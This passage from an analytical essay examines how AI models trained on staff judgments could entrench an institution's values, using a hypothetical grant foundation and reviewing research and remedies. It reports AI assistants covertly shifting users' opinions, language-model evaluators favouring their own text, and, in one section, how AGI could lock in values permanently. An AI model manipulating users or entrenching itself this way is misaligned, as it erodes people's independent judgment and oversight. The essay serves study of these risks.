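The distortion stays the same size if officers only defer to the model, and it disappears when the foundation switches the model off. But if officers come to agree with the model, the distortion grows every year and remains after the switch-off. Both distortions arise because the model always recommends the majority's choice. If it recommended the newcomer 30% of the time, and officers deferred equally often in both directions, their changed decisions would cancel out and the recorded share would stay at 30%.

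There is evidence that an AI system can still influence people after they stop receiving its advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a deliberately biased system. When they later did the task without help, they kept making the system's errors. These were factual errors, though, and people may hold on to their values more firmly than to their factual judgments.

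Experiments on AI-assisted writing test effects on opinions, which are closer to values. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

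*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. An AI assistant suggested biased sentence completions, and the attitudes people reported afterwards moved towards its position. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People usually have moral views on these questions.

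The participants did not notice the change in their opinions. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the AI's bias to them before or after the exercise did not reduce its influence. A notice reminding the foundation's staff that the model learned from their own ratings may therefore do little to make officers discount the model. But officers may learn more from years of seeing the model make mistakes than participants learned from one explanation.

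These studies use deliberately slanted assistants and measure attitudes soon after the writing task. An officer who drafts assessments with a model every working day has far more exposure than the participants did. She also knows more about the subject and has stronger opinions about it, so her views could shift more or less than theirs did.

An AI's influence can weaken a shared opinion as well as reinforce it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) describes experiments in which people made more stereotyped choices when an AI's recommendations supported common gender stereotypes, and less stereotyped choices when the recommendations challenged those stereotypes. The same happened when ChatGPT wrote short character descriptions to explain the recommendations. A model trained only on incumbents is poorly suited to weakening the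 opinions they share, because it mostly repeats their own opinions back to them.

### Narrower writing and familiar resumes

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno summarize controlled studies in which generative AI raised the quality or novelty of individual stories and ideas but made different people's output more alike. They compare this with research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Sharing an algorithm can leave decision-makers worse off as a group, even though each may decide more accurately with it.

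At the foundation, an officer's assessments may become clearer and better argued once she drafts them with the model. Her manager would notice the improvement, but nobody would notice the loss of variety without comparing many officers' assessments. March's model shows a similar pattern, in which fast learners benefit individually but leave the group worse off.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect homogenization to be strongest where people use few models and have little access to other expertise. If they are right, a single institution is at greater risk than society as a whole. A foundation can easily give all its staff one model and stop using outside readers, while the public has several competing chatbots and many other sources of advice.

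Some recruits have worked with the model before they arrive, so the opinions they bring may not be fresh. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models acting as evaluators prefer resumes they wrote to equivalent resumes written by people. The preference remained after the study controlled for content quality, and it was stronger in larger models. An employer that screens applicants with a popular model would therefore favor those who wrote their resumes with it.

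This adds a filter to the ones in Schneider's theory, since it selects people for the tool they use, though not necessarily for their values. Someone who polishes a resume with a chatbot may still disagree with the foundation's majority. But if the same people later draft their assessments with the same model, the foundation will record those assessments as newcomers' independent judgments. It would then count the model's influence twice, through people it hired to correct the model.

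The problem could also affect grant proposals. If a screening model gave higher scores to text resembling its own, applicants would learn to write with that model, and its next round of training examples would contain more proposals in its style. The hiring study does not test this. A funder could check for the scoring bias by having the model score pairs of proposals that differ only in whether a person or the model wrote the prose.

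### The study that is missing

No published study seems to have followed the full loop inside one organization, in which a model learns from members' judgments, changes what those members believe, and then learns from the changed judgments. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote in June 2026 that the more general loop, in which homogenized human output becomes training data, "remains unstudied." The trading-desk study came close, but it was short and had an outside standard of success that the foundation lacks.

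Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are well placed to run randomized experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. An institution could run a simpler experiment on itself by recording each officer's rating before and after they see the model's recommendation. It would then retrain one copy of the model on the initial ratings and another on the revised ones, and show officers only the second copy's advice. If the two copies diverged over several rounds, the model's influence would be feeding back into its training.

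The model would still have some influence on the first ratings, because officers would remember its earlier advice. To measure how much of that influence lasted, the institution could withdraw the model from a random half of the staff for six months. If their ratings returned to what they were before the model arrived, the staff would have been deferring to it, and the values behind their ratings would not have become entrenched. With 40 officers, chance could easily hide a moderate effect, so several institutions would need to run the same experiment and pool their results.

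## What normally lets institutions change, and what AI does to it

Even if such an experiment showed that a model had narrowed the views of an institution's staff, those views could still change. New recruits, the departure of a dominant figure, dissent, competition or an outside shock might reopen them, and they stay fixed only if all five fail. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance per year of reopening them. The chance that none does so in 20 years is then 0.6%. It would rise to 13% if AI completely disabled three of the five, and to 8% if AI halved the yearly chance of each. Evidence that AI weakens one of these forces is therefore only weak evidence of lock-in.

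### Newcomers

In March's simulations, turnover helped when recruits held beliefs that the organization did not share. An employer that hires fewer people has fewer chances to bring in such recruits, and US payroll records suggest that AI may be reducing the hiring of young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms that use ADP payroll. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable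 gap.

The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave. Hiring and departures have both slowed across all age groups, so existing staff are staying longer. If 10% of a staff leaves each year, half of the original members are gone after about six and a half years, but at 5% that takes more than 13 years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing the labor market, not measuring AI's effect on it. Young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Education is the rival explanation that makes the most difference, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and the pandemic disrupted schooling. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. But the adjustment may also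 remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach.

The trend also began before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed a pandemic boom, so about 17 remain to be explained. Rising interest rates seem to explain little of the decline. The role of remote work is more disputed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that accounting for it makes little difference, but a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online profiles and job postings, found that doing so weakened the link with AI considerably. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the decline was steepest where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, a pattern the other explanations do not predict.

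The national evidence is weaker. For 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of 2 points, which could be due to chance, while the payroll data show 13. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. In education, health and public administration, however, the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its data may partly explain this. Still, these sectors include many of the public institutions whose values matter most to outsiders, and the evidence that AI is shutting newcomers out of them is weak.

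Payroll data also don't measure employees' opinions. An employer that hires fewer 22-year-olds may hire more 40-year-olds from elsewhere, whose views could differ from current members' views just as much as younger recruits' would. How an institution selects recruits probably matters more than a moderate fall in their number, since recruits who all agree with its AI model bring no outside opinions.

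### Firms that stop training experts

Newcomers often need years of experience before they can change how an institution works. In a working paper, *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) models a firm in which newcomers stop getting that experience. The results depend on the model's assumptions.

In the model, juniors do codified work, such as routine drafting, and seniors do work that requires judgment. AI raises juniors' output by 49% and seniors' by 19%, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs 33% fewer juniors but only 16% fewer seniors. The number of juniors is lowest in 2027. After that, the AI tool covers more of what seniors used to do, and the firm gives this work to juniors, who cost less. Juniors' share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035, so the model does not predict a permanent shortage of newcomers.

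Catrinescu predicts a shortage of newcomers who become experts, assuming that people develop judgment only by practicing, without AI, on work that AI cannot do. Suppose the codified share of a firm's work rises from 50% to 80%. If each junior's output stays the same, the firm needs 60% more juniors, but the work that could train them falls by 60%. The supply of new seniors then drops by 36% (1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64), even if the juniors never use AI.

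In the main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032 onward. It loses 1.5% of its output by 2035 and 9% by 2050, but the senior effort available for problems the tool cannot handle falls by 41% to 79% over the same period. The model is about skill rather than values, but losing skill can also entrench values, as it would at a foundation that could no longer run a full review.

Two studies that Catrinescu cites give the assumption some support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. After AI came into routine use, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4%. The comparison was not randomized and covered only three months before and three months after the change. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different forms of access to a chatbot. Unrestricted access lowered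 their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, but a version that withheld solutions did not lower them. The loss of skill may therefore depend on how an institution uses AI.

The dates in the model are much less certain because Catrinescu sets the pace of adoption in advance and has no measurement of how quickly AI absorbs experts' judgment. The model reproduces the direction of the payroll gap, but some rival explanations would too. Firms can also anticipate the problem. IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

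### When a dominant figure leaves

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this in the life sciences. It identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, then compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with some 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

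After a star scientist's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase came mainly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers that reached the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, with no clear rise in the number that few people cited.

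Few stars had been able to block these outsiders directly. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders' papers increased most after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. A star's influence could also continue after death. Outsiders' papers did not increase where a highly cited star's collaborators had sat on the grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons between subfields as correlations rather than proof of causation.

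The study is good evidence that a departure can change a field's direction, but not that it makes the field more productive overall. The outsiders published no more in total, because their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their papers also did not generally overturn what the subfield believed.

Forethought extends Planck's remark to moral progress. If society improves partly because each generation starts afresh, people who can design their successors' values may end that process. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale at the foundation, where a model trained on a founding director's ratings would keep recommending the projects she liked after she retired, much as a star scientist's collaborators can keep outsiders out of a field. Newcomers who knew this might not apply even after she left. No experiment has tested whether a model can deter outsiders as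 a living authority does. But the foundation could switch the model off on the director's last day, which would be easier than removing her loyal colleagues.

### Dissent and exit

Staff who disagree with an institution can argue, refuse to cooperate or leave. Meta, for example, let its employees pause the recording of their work after many objected. The influence of staff who object depends partly on how much the institution needs them.

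AI can reduce an institution's need for the work of members who dissent. Suppose a foundation has 40 officers and needs 30 to run a grant round. If the 12 who favor newcomers walk out, the remaining 28 cannot finish the work, so the board has a reason to negotiate. If a screening model cuts the number needed to 20, the board can let the 12 leave, which entrenches the majority's view.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which sufficiently capable AI could do all the work an institution needs to survive. Institutions today have to delegate that work to people with goals of their own. Forethought adds that a dictator who could design a loyal population would not need to watch it.

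AI can also strengthen dissent. With a model's help, a single officer could go through hundreds of old rejections and write up a case that once needed a committee. Her argument would be better and take less work to produce, but the board could still ignore it.

### Rivals that share a vendor

Competition can change a whole sector even if no institution in it changes its views, as partly happened with the politics of US business leaders. Rivals can also change an institution by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Japan's government had almost completely suppressed guns but wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

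AI may make it easier to start a rival institution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that applications to form US businesses are well above pre-pandemic levels, and that startups built around AI may need fewer people. But a rival only offers an alternative if it makes different decisions, and it may use the same AI model as everyone else.

Gârbacea points out that developers train models on the preferences of a few thousand people, collected at one point in time, and then offer those models to billions. In Catrinescu's model, the vendor learns from the whole market, so its tool spreads common ways of working to every firm, regardless of what any one firm does. The only exception is work specific to a firm, such as dealing with its own clients and old systems. Both papers give reasons to expect institutions to grow more alike, but neither measures whether they have.

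Such similarity can matter even if no single institution becomes stricter. Suppose a newcomer applies to five foundations and has a 30% chance of acceptance at each. If the foundations decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five follow the same model and it gives each the same answer, the chance is 30%.

A shared model can still make each foundation less dependent on its current staff. If a foundation's staff all favor established teams and the vendor's model favors newcomers, following the model in some cases makes that foundation's decisions more varied. But every other client picks up the same preference for newcomers, so decisions become more alike across foundations.

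This also makes each update matter more. If the vendor corrects a bias against newcomers, their chances may improve at all five foundations within a day, faster than any campaign could persuade five separate staffs. A faulty update would spread just as fast, and no rival would still be using a different method that could reveal the error. Clients can reduce their dependence on the vendor's updates by giving the model their own instructions or training examples.

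### Outside shocks

A shock can discredit a policy that years of argument failed to change, or give an advantage to people with different values. Finnveden and colleagues mention agriculture, which probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. AI is also such a shock, and institutions that adopt it may have to reconsider what their staff are for.

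Once a foundation's officers depend on its AI model, the next shock may be harder to handle. Suppose a new disease appears and the model ranks proposals by their resemblance to past winners, none of which concerned that disease. Officers who have always worked with the model may not notice what it misses. In Catrinescu's model, a firm that has run short of senior staff needs years of unassisted practice to train replacements. But in the simulations that added machine learners to March's model, good systems helped more when reality changed faster. The foundation could also adjust its model within days of recognizing the problem, so the danger is greatest before anyone does.

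### The long-run argument for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could close all of these routes to change at once. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

An institution with AGI could store an AI system that embodies its values and keep copies in many places. Digital error correction would keep the copies intact for millions of years. AI systems would do all the work, so the institution would not depend on people who might grow old, rebel or raise children with different values. Systems that learn as they work might still change their goals, but the institution could check them against an untouched copy of the original or have many copies vote. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of thought that might lead to new values.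 If it also had uncontested military and economic power, it could stop rivals from forming and rebuild after natural disasters.

Forethought imagines a government that uses this method to enforce a constitution. Loading the original AI to settle a dispute would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are fairly confident that such an institution could preserve information and defend itself. They are less sure that anyone can give AI the intended values and keep those values stable, because nobody had solved that problem when they wrote in 2022. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

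Lock-in can happen in stages. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which short periods of entrenchment turn into longer ones. A government might first secure its power for a few decades, then use that time to develop ways to secure it for centuries. If this is right, entrenchment that looks temporary could matter a great deal, at least when the institution is strong enough to keep extending it.

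Only part of this argument applies to ordinary institutions today. The foundation's model already does not retire, and the technical team can copy it exactly. But it cannot stop the board from deleting it, a court from overruling it or donors from taking their money elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that, even with AGI, a less powerful institution could pursue its values until something outside stopped it, and many things can stop a foundation. The argument applies more directly to governments, which control police and armies. Forethought thinks a single country could use AGI to lock in its values within its borders, though they would last indefinitely only if the country kept its share of global power.

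### Why a model may be easier to change than a staff

The properties that could make AI permanent also make it easy to replace. If the board wants newcomers to have a better chance, the technical team can retrain the model on new examples within weeks or change its instructions. Changing the instructions was enough for some models in the European Court of Human Rights experiment. People usually change more slowly, as the executives' political donations suggest.

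A model's tendencies are also easier to measure. Finnveden and colleagues note that developers can test an AI system in many simulated situations. The foundation could give its model thousands of pairs of proposals that differ only in whether the applicant is established, and count how often it prefers the established applicant. It could not do this with its officers, who would get tired and notice the pattern. The test could reveal an unstated value that has guided the staff for years, and the 12 could take the result to the board.

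These advantages make change easier, but the incumbents still decide whether to run the test and what to do about the result. They may also retrain the model on their own new decisions. Even if the model is changed, its earlier influence on people may remain, as the medical-image experiment suggests.

Making an institution easier to change can also remove useful protection. Suppose the foundation has long judged proposals without looking at applicants' names. A new director who wanted to favor friends would once have had to persuade or replace dozens of officers, any of whom could refuse or complain in public. If a model makes most of the decisions, the director may need only one engineer who is willing to alter it.

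AI could therefore make an institution easier to change for the people who control the model and harder for everyone else. The foundation's board could reverse its policy on newcomers in a month, while the 12 officers would have less influence than before because the foundation could manage without them.

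## Ways to keep a trained system open to change

Making a model easy to edit mainly helps the people who control it. Other remedies change what it learns from, whose judgments count, or how much the staff depend on the model. Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't fix the others.

### Training on outcomes

A model trained on experts' decisions also learns to overlook what the experts overlook. Developers can avoid this by training it instead on the result the decisions are meant to achieve. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses an example, a 2021 study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues, who built their algorithm to remedy a disparity between groups of patients.

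Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays using a decades-old scale that comes from research on white British patients. In the US data that Pierson and colleagues used, Black patients reported pain that was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a standard questionnaire. Among patients with the same X-ray grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. The grades accounted for only 9% of the original gap, which suggested that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

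Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade doctors gave. On X-rays from other patients, its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in reported pain. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the doctors' scale missed, and a model trained to copy the grades would have missed them too.

The benefit also depended on the mix of patients in the training data. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but mixed samples accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. So the new target helped even without a mixed sample, and a mixed sample roughly doubled the benefit. But the main network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, against 10% for the grades, and the study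 did not test whether using the predictions improves treatment.

Knee pain suits this method unusually well. Every patient in the study reported their pain, whether or not a doctor had treated it, so the selective labels problem did not arise. Almost everyone agrees that treating a knee should reduce the patient's pain, but the foundation's staff don't agree on what makes a grant successful. If the 28 who favor established teams define success as the number of papers published, a model trained on outcomes will still learn their values, even though the measure seems more neutral.

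A foundation for rare diseases could instead ask patients whether the research it funded addressed a problem they have. People outside the staff would then judge success, although the staff would still choose which patients to ask. This would also take years, because patients can judge a project only once it has produced something.

### Exploring on purpose

A funder can learn how newcomers' projects turn out only by funding some of them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested a systematic way of taking such chances, using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

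Li and colleagues built two models from the records of past interviews. The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × *B*

*B* = √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*))

Here *x* lists the applicant's features, such as degrees and work history, and *x̄* is the average of those features. The matrix *V* adds up how much the features vary across the training data. An applicant therefore gets a large bonus for differing from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. The factor of 1.96 makes the score an optimistic estimate, near the top of the range consistent with the data.

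The formula is easier to follow with a single feature, whether a team is a newcomer or established. Suppose the foundation has funded *n* projects, *w* from newcomers and *e* from established teams, and takes the average over those projects. Then *B* is √(*e*/(*nw*)) for a newcomer and √(*w*/(*ne*)) for an established team. In the table, half of the established teams' projects succeed.

| Funded so far | Newcomers' success rate | Newcomer's score | Established team's score |
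|---|---|---|---|
| 10 newcomers, 90 established teams | 40% | 0.40 + 0.59 = 0.99 | 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57 |
| 150 newcomers, 300 established teams | 40% | 0.40 + 0.13 = 0.53 | 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57 |
| 150 newcomers, 300 established teams | 60% | 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73 | 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57 |

With only ten newcomers on file, the model's bonus for uncertainty is large enough to favor them despite their lower success rate. After 150, the bonus has shrunk and the model chooses mainly by success rate. If newcomers do succeed only 40% of the time, the foundation ends up with about 14 fewer successful projects because of the 140 extra grants it made to find this out.

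At the company, exploring cost little:

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, both models picked far more applicants whom the company would go on to hire. The standard model more than halved the share of picks who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it without being instructed to. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the share was 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

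They also gave the standard model a quota that matched its choices to the mix of applicants. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' rate. Li and colleagues think the quota failed because it required roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant in every batch of 100, however strong or weak that batch was. The exploring model could take several from one batch and none from the next.

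The hiring rates for the models are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances of being hired from interviewed applicants with similar resumes. This method would overstate the models' success if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that are not in the data. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the stricter recruiters did not pick better candidates, which suggests that recruiters had no such insight.

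A simulation in the same paper bears most directly on entrenchment. Li and colleagues made Black applicants' chances of being hired rise steadily over a year. The exploring model adjusted its choices quickly. The standard model took much longer because it rarely selected the applicants whose results would have shown that it was out of date. When a group's chances fell instead, the exploring model selected fewer applicants from that group, which a fixed quota would not have done.

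However, "quality" in this study means getting and accepting a job offer, and the company's own staff vote on offers after grading candidates on cultural fit, among other things. The exploring model therefore finds unusual people whom incumbents like. At the foundation, if the 28 rate how well each newcomer's project turned out, the model will mostly learn their opinion of newcomers. Exploration works best when somebody else judges the outcome.

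The bonus also fades permanently if old cases are never removed from the training data. This formula would give a foundation that funded 150 newcomers in the 2020s little reason to try newcomers again in the 2040s, even if research had changed completely. Removing old cases from the data would restore the bonus.

### Seats for people who are not in the room

Besides using exploration to vary the cases a model sees, developers can vary who judges those cases. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how each person who labeled the training data would judge a new case. The developer then assigns the 12 seats on an imaginary jury to particular kinds of people. The system fills the seats 100 times with randomly chosen labelers who fit those descriptions and reports the median of the 100 verdicts.

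Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries that would decide which comments are toxic. The 16 juries they could analyze had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied. On average, a jury reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. People had disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the others.

The predictions were also reasonably accurate. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, they differed from the individual opinions of the jurors the moderators chose by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. In a broader test, the classifier's error was 0.90. Using people's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also using each person's identity reduced it to 0.61. An institution that keeps each person's judgments separate can therefore represent them much better than one that records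 only their group.

Suppose the foundation gives six seats to current staff, three to former officers and three to outside researchers, and that established teams are favored by 70% of staff, 40% of former officers and 30% of researchers. The jury leans towards the established team by 52.5% to 47.5%. Moving one seat from the staff to the researchers reverses this, to 49% against 51%. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest such change automatically, which would show the board when a recommendation depends on who got the seats.

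The person running the system still assigns those seats, and could fill all 12 with people who agree with the majority. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it. They also warn that an organization could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. In an institution with only 40 staff, publishing the composition also raises a privacy problem, because colleagues could easily work out who holds which view.

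The method can seat only people whose judgments are in the data, so the foundation would have to collect ratings from rejected applicants and ask departing officers to rate a set of proposals. Anthropic's public consultation produced a principle that the company's staff had left out, which suggests that the effort is worthwhile. But a juror's predicted judgments don't change in response to new arguments, so former officers should get the chance to update their ratings.

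A rule for real reviewers can protect a minority more simply. At la Caixa, for example, either of two reviewers can rescue a flagged proposal. If the 40-person foundation drew two officers at random, there would be a 52% chance that at least one belonged to the 12 who favor newcomers. If it instead drew three and decided by majority vote, those who favor newcomers would prevail only about 21% of the time. Letting either reviewer rescue a proposal also means that more weak proposals survive to full review, and it protects the minority less as the minority shrinks. If the 12 became 7, the chance of drawing at least one of them in a pair would fall to 32%.

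### Putting dates on judgments and models

Old judgments can outweigh new ones because there are more of them. Suppose the foundation has ten years of ratings that favor established teams by 70 to 30, and staff opinion then reverses to 30 to 70. If every rating counts equally, the majority in the training data takes another ten years to change. Using only the last five years of ratings shortens this to two and a half years, and halving a rating's weight every two years shortens it to about two.

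*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this kind of problem in whole populations that use AI frequently. Using mathematical analysis and simulation, it highlights the risk of value lock-in when the alignment method does not adapt as norms change.

Discounting old ratings makes the model easier to change, which reduces entrenchment, but it also makes the model follow the staff more closely as they become more alike, a particular problem inside an institution. If 12 of 40 officers favored newcomers for ten years and only 7 did in the year since, newcomers would get 29% of the votes in the full files but only 17.5% in the latest year. A foundation worried about both entrenchment and growing uniformity could discount old ratings and reserve a fixed weight for former members.

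An expiry date instead limits how long the model has authority. The board could have the model stop screening proposals after three years unless the board votes to renew it. Supporters would then have to argue for keeping the model, rather than critics having to argue for removing it. Before the vote, the 12 could present examples of good proposals that the model ranked low.

An expiry date is credible only if the foundation can still work without the model. It would have to keep enough experienced readers to take over, and give them regular practice. Sending a random 5% of 700 proposals through full human review each year would mean 35 extra reviews. These reviews would also provide a check on the model's rejections, which nobody otherwise examines. A board that renews the model every time without discussion would gain nothing from expiry dates. The argument for them rests on this reasoning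 rather than on measured results.

### Keeping several models

If one model has picked up a mistake, a second model with different training may reveal it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models hold up better than one when repeatedly trained on their own output. They split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. In each round, they pooled and shuffled the new text the models wrote, then divided it among the models as training data for the next round. They measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

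A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. The number of models with the best average performance over all rounds so far rose from one in the first few rounds to four after ten. With larger models, it rose to 16.

Hodel and West suggest that a model has little to learn from its own text, but that a model with a different history may learn more from it. They add that training on less data helps when the data are poor. Each model in a large group trains on less data, so some of the benefit may come from training on less bad text. Their follow-up tests suggest that neither the size of the training sets nor the number of models fully explains the results.

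These were small models predicting text, with no people involved, so the best numbers are of little use to an institution. The researchers' method of creating variety would also do little for the foundation. If it divided its 40 staff at random into four groups of ten and trained a model on each, there would be about a 90% chance that no group had a majority favoring newcomers. All four models would then tend to recommend established teams, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

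The foundation would do better to train one model on the 12 and another on the 28, and to send proposals to a meeting when the two models disagree. The views of the 12 would then still count in screening even if some of them left. The foundation would need to know who holds which view, and the model trained on the 12 would need new ratings from people who share their view, or it would slowly go out of date.

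Using separate models for different groups of staff can also weaken the feedback between staff and AI. At a mutual trust of 0.2, a model shared by all 40 officers is above the lock-in threshold, but a model that learns from and advises only ten of them is below it, provided the groups do not influence one another.

Replacing an old model with the vendor's latest version may not add variety. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive models in three families and found that the values they expressed became more concentrated from one generation to the next, most clearly from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Some of this change may come from greater coherence, since early models often contradicted themselves. A foundation that keeps its old model can run both versions on the same proposals and see which views no longer appear.

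### Judgments made without AI

An institution can also keep records of judgments that people made without AI advice, both to compare with the current model and to use as a starting point for a new one. In the experiment by Hodel and West, replacing 10% of the machine-written text with original text in each round generally improved performance. But it hardly changed the number of models that worked best, so adding original text did not remove the need for a variety of models.

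Their original text stayed the same throughout, but the people who supply an institution's fresh judgments can change. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that clean data cannot make those people independent again.

If the foundation's officers have come to agree with the model, hiding its recommendations will not bring back their earlier views. Their new ratings would still reflect the model's influence, even though nobody saw its advice while making them.

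To keep some people independent, the foundation would have to limit their contact with the model over a long period. Four of the 40 officers could work without it for two years at a time, and recruits could do so for their first year. The foundation would lose some of the time that the model saves. The separation would also be incomplete, because those officers would still talk to colleagues who use the model and may have used similar chatbots for years.

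### Predicting how values will change

All of these remedies are meant to let the model change after people's values do. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that AI should learn how moral views have changed and anticipate how they will change next. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of that time.

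The project sets an AI three tasks: keeping up with values as they change from century to century, predicting later values from earlier ones, and interacting with simulated people whose values it also influences. The third task reproduces the feedback loop. The researchers measure values with 5,104 questions on morality and worldview. In the second and third tasks, they score the AI by how closely the resulting values match those of later centuries.

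Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain a model on current values with methods that extend the trend in how values have changed. Across three tasks and two training techniques, each approach did best in three of the six combinations. In one of the combinations where retraining did best, the trend-based methods had damaged the model too badly to finish. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the results give no reason to prefer predicting values to retraining on current ones.

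The scoring is a deeper problem because it treats later values as better. The abolition of slavery fits that assumption, but many other changes do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers increasingly see progress as merely possible, local and non-linear, so extending a trend is a doubtful way to find it. The texts are also almost entirely in English, and the researchers found that the historical models reflected the values of their centuries only to a limited extent.

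Inside an institution, extending the trend could be harmful. If the number of officers who favor newcomers has fallen from 12 to 7 in three years, a straight line predicts 2 after three more years. A model that aimed at this forecast would stop favoring newcomers sooner than the staff did, and would treat the effects of hiring and departures as moral progress. Another limit, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, is that methods based on data may only amplify existing moral ideas and never produce new ones. They suggest that AI could help people reason about moral philosophy instead.

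The foundation could use the task of keeping up as a yearly test. It could invent a policy change, give ratings that follow the new policy to a copy of its model, and count how many ratings it takes to change the recommendations. If the number grows from year to year, the model is becoming harder to change, and the board would find this out before it needed to change anything.

### When an institution should stay the same

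Some institutions have good reasons to resist change. People plan their lives around the law, so a court that followed each year's majority opinion would fail them even if every new opinion were slightly better than the last. A donor who leaves money for research on a rare disease expects the charity to spend it on that disease even after fashions change. Continuity can also protect a minority, since a rule that is hard to remove may be the only restraint on a temporary majority.

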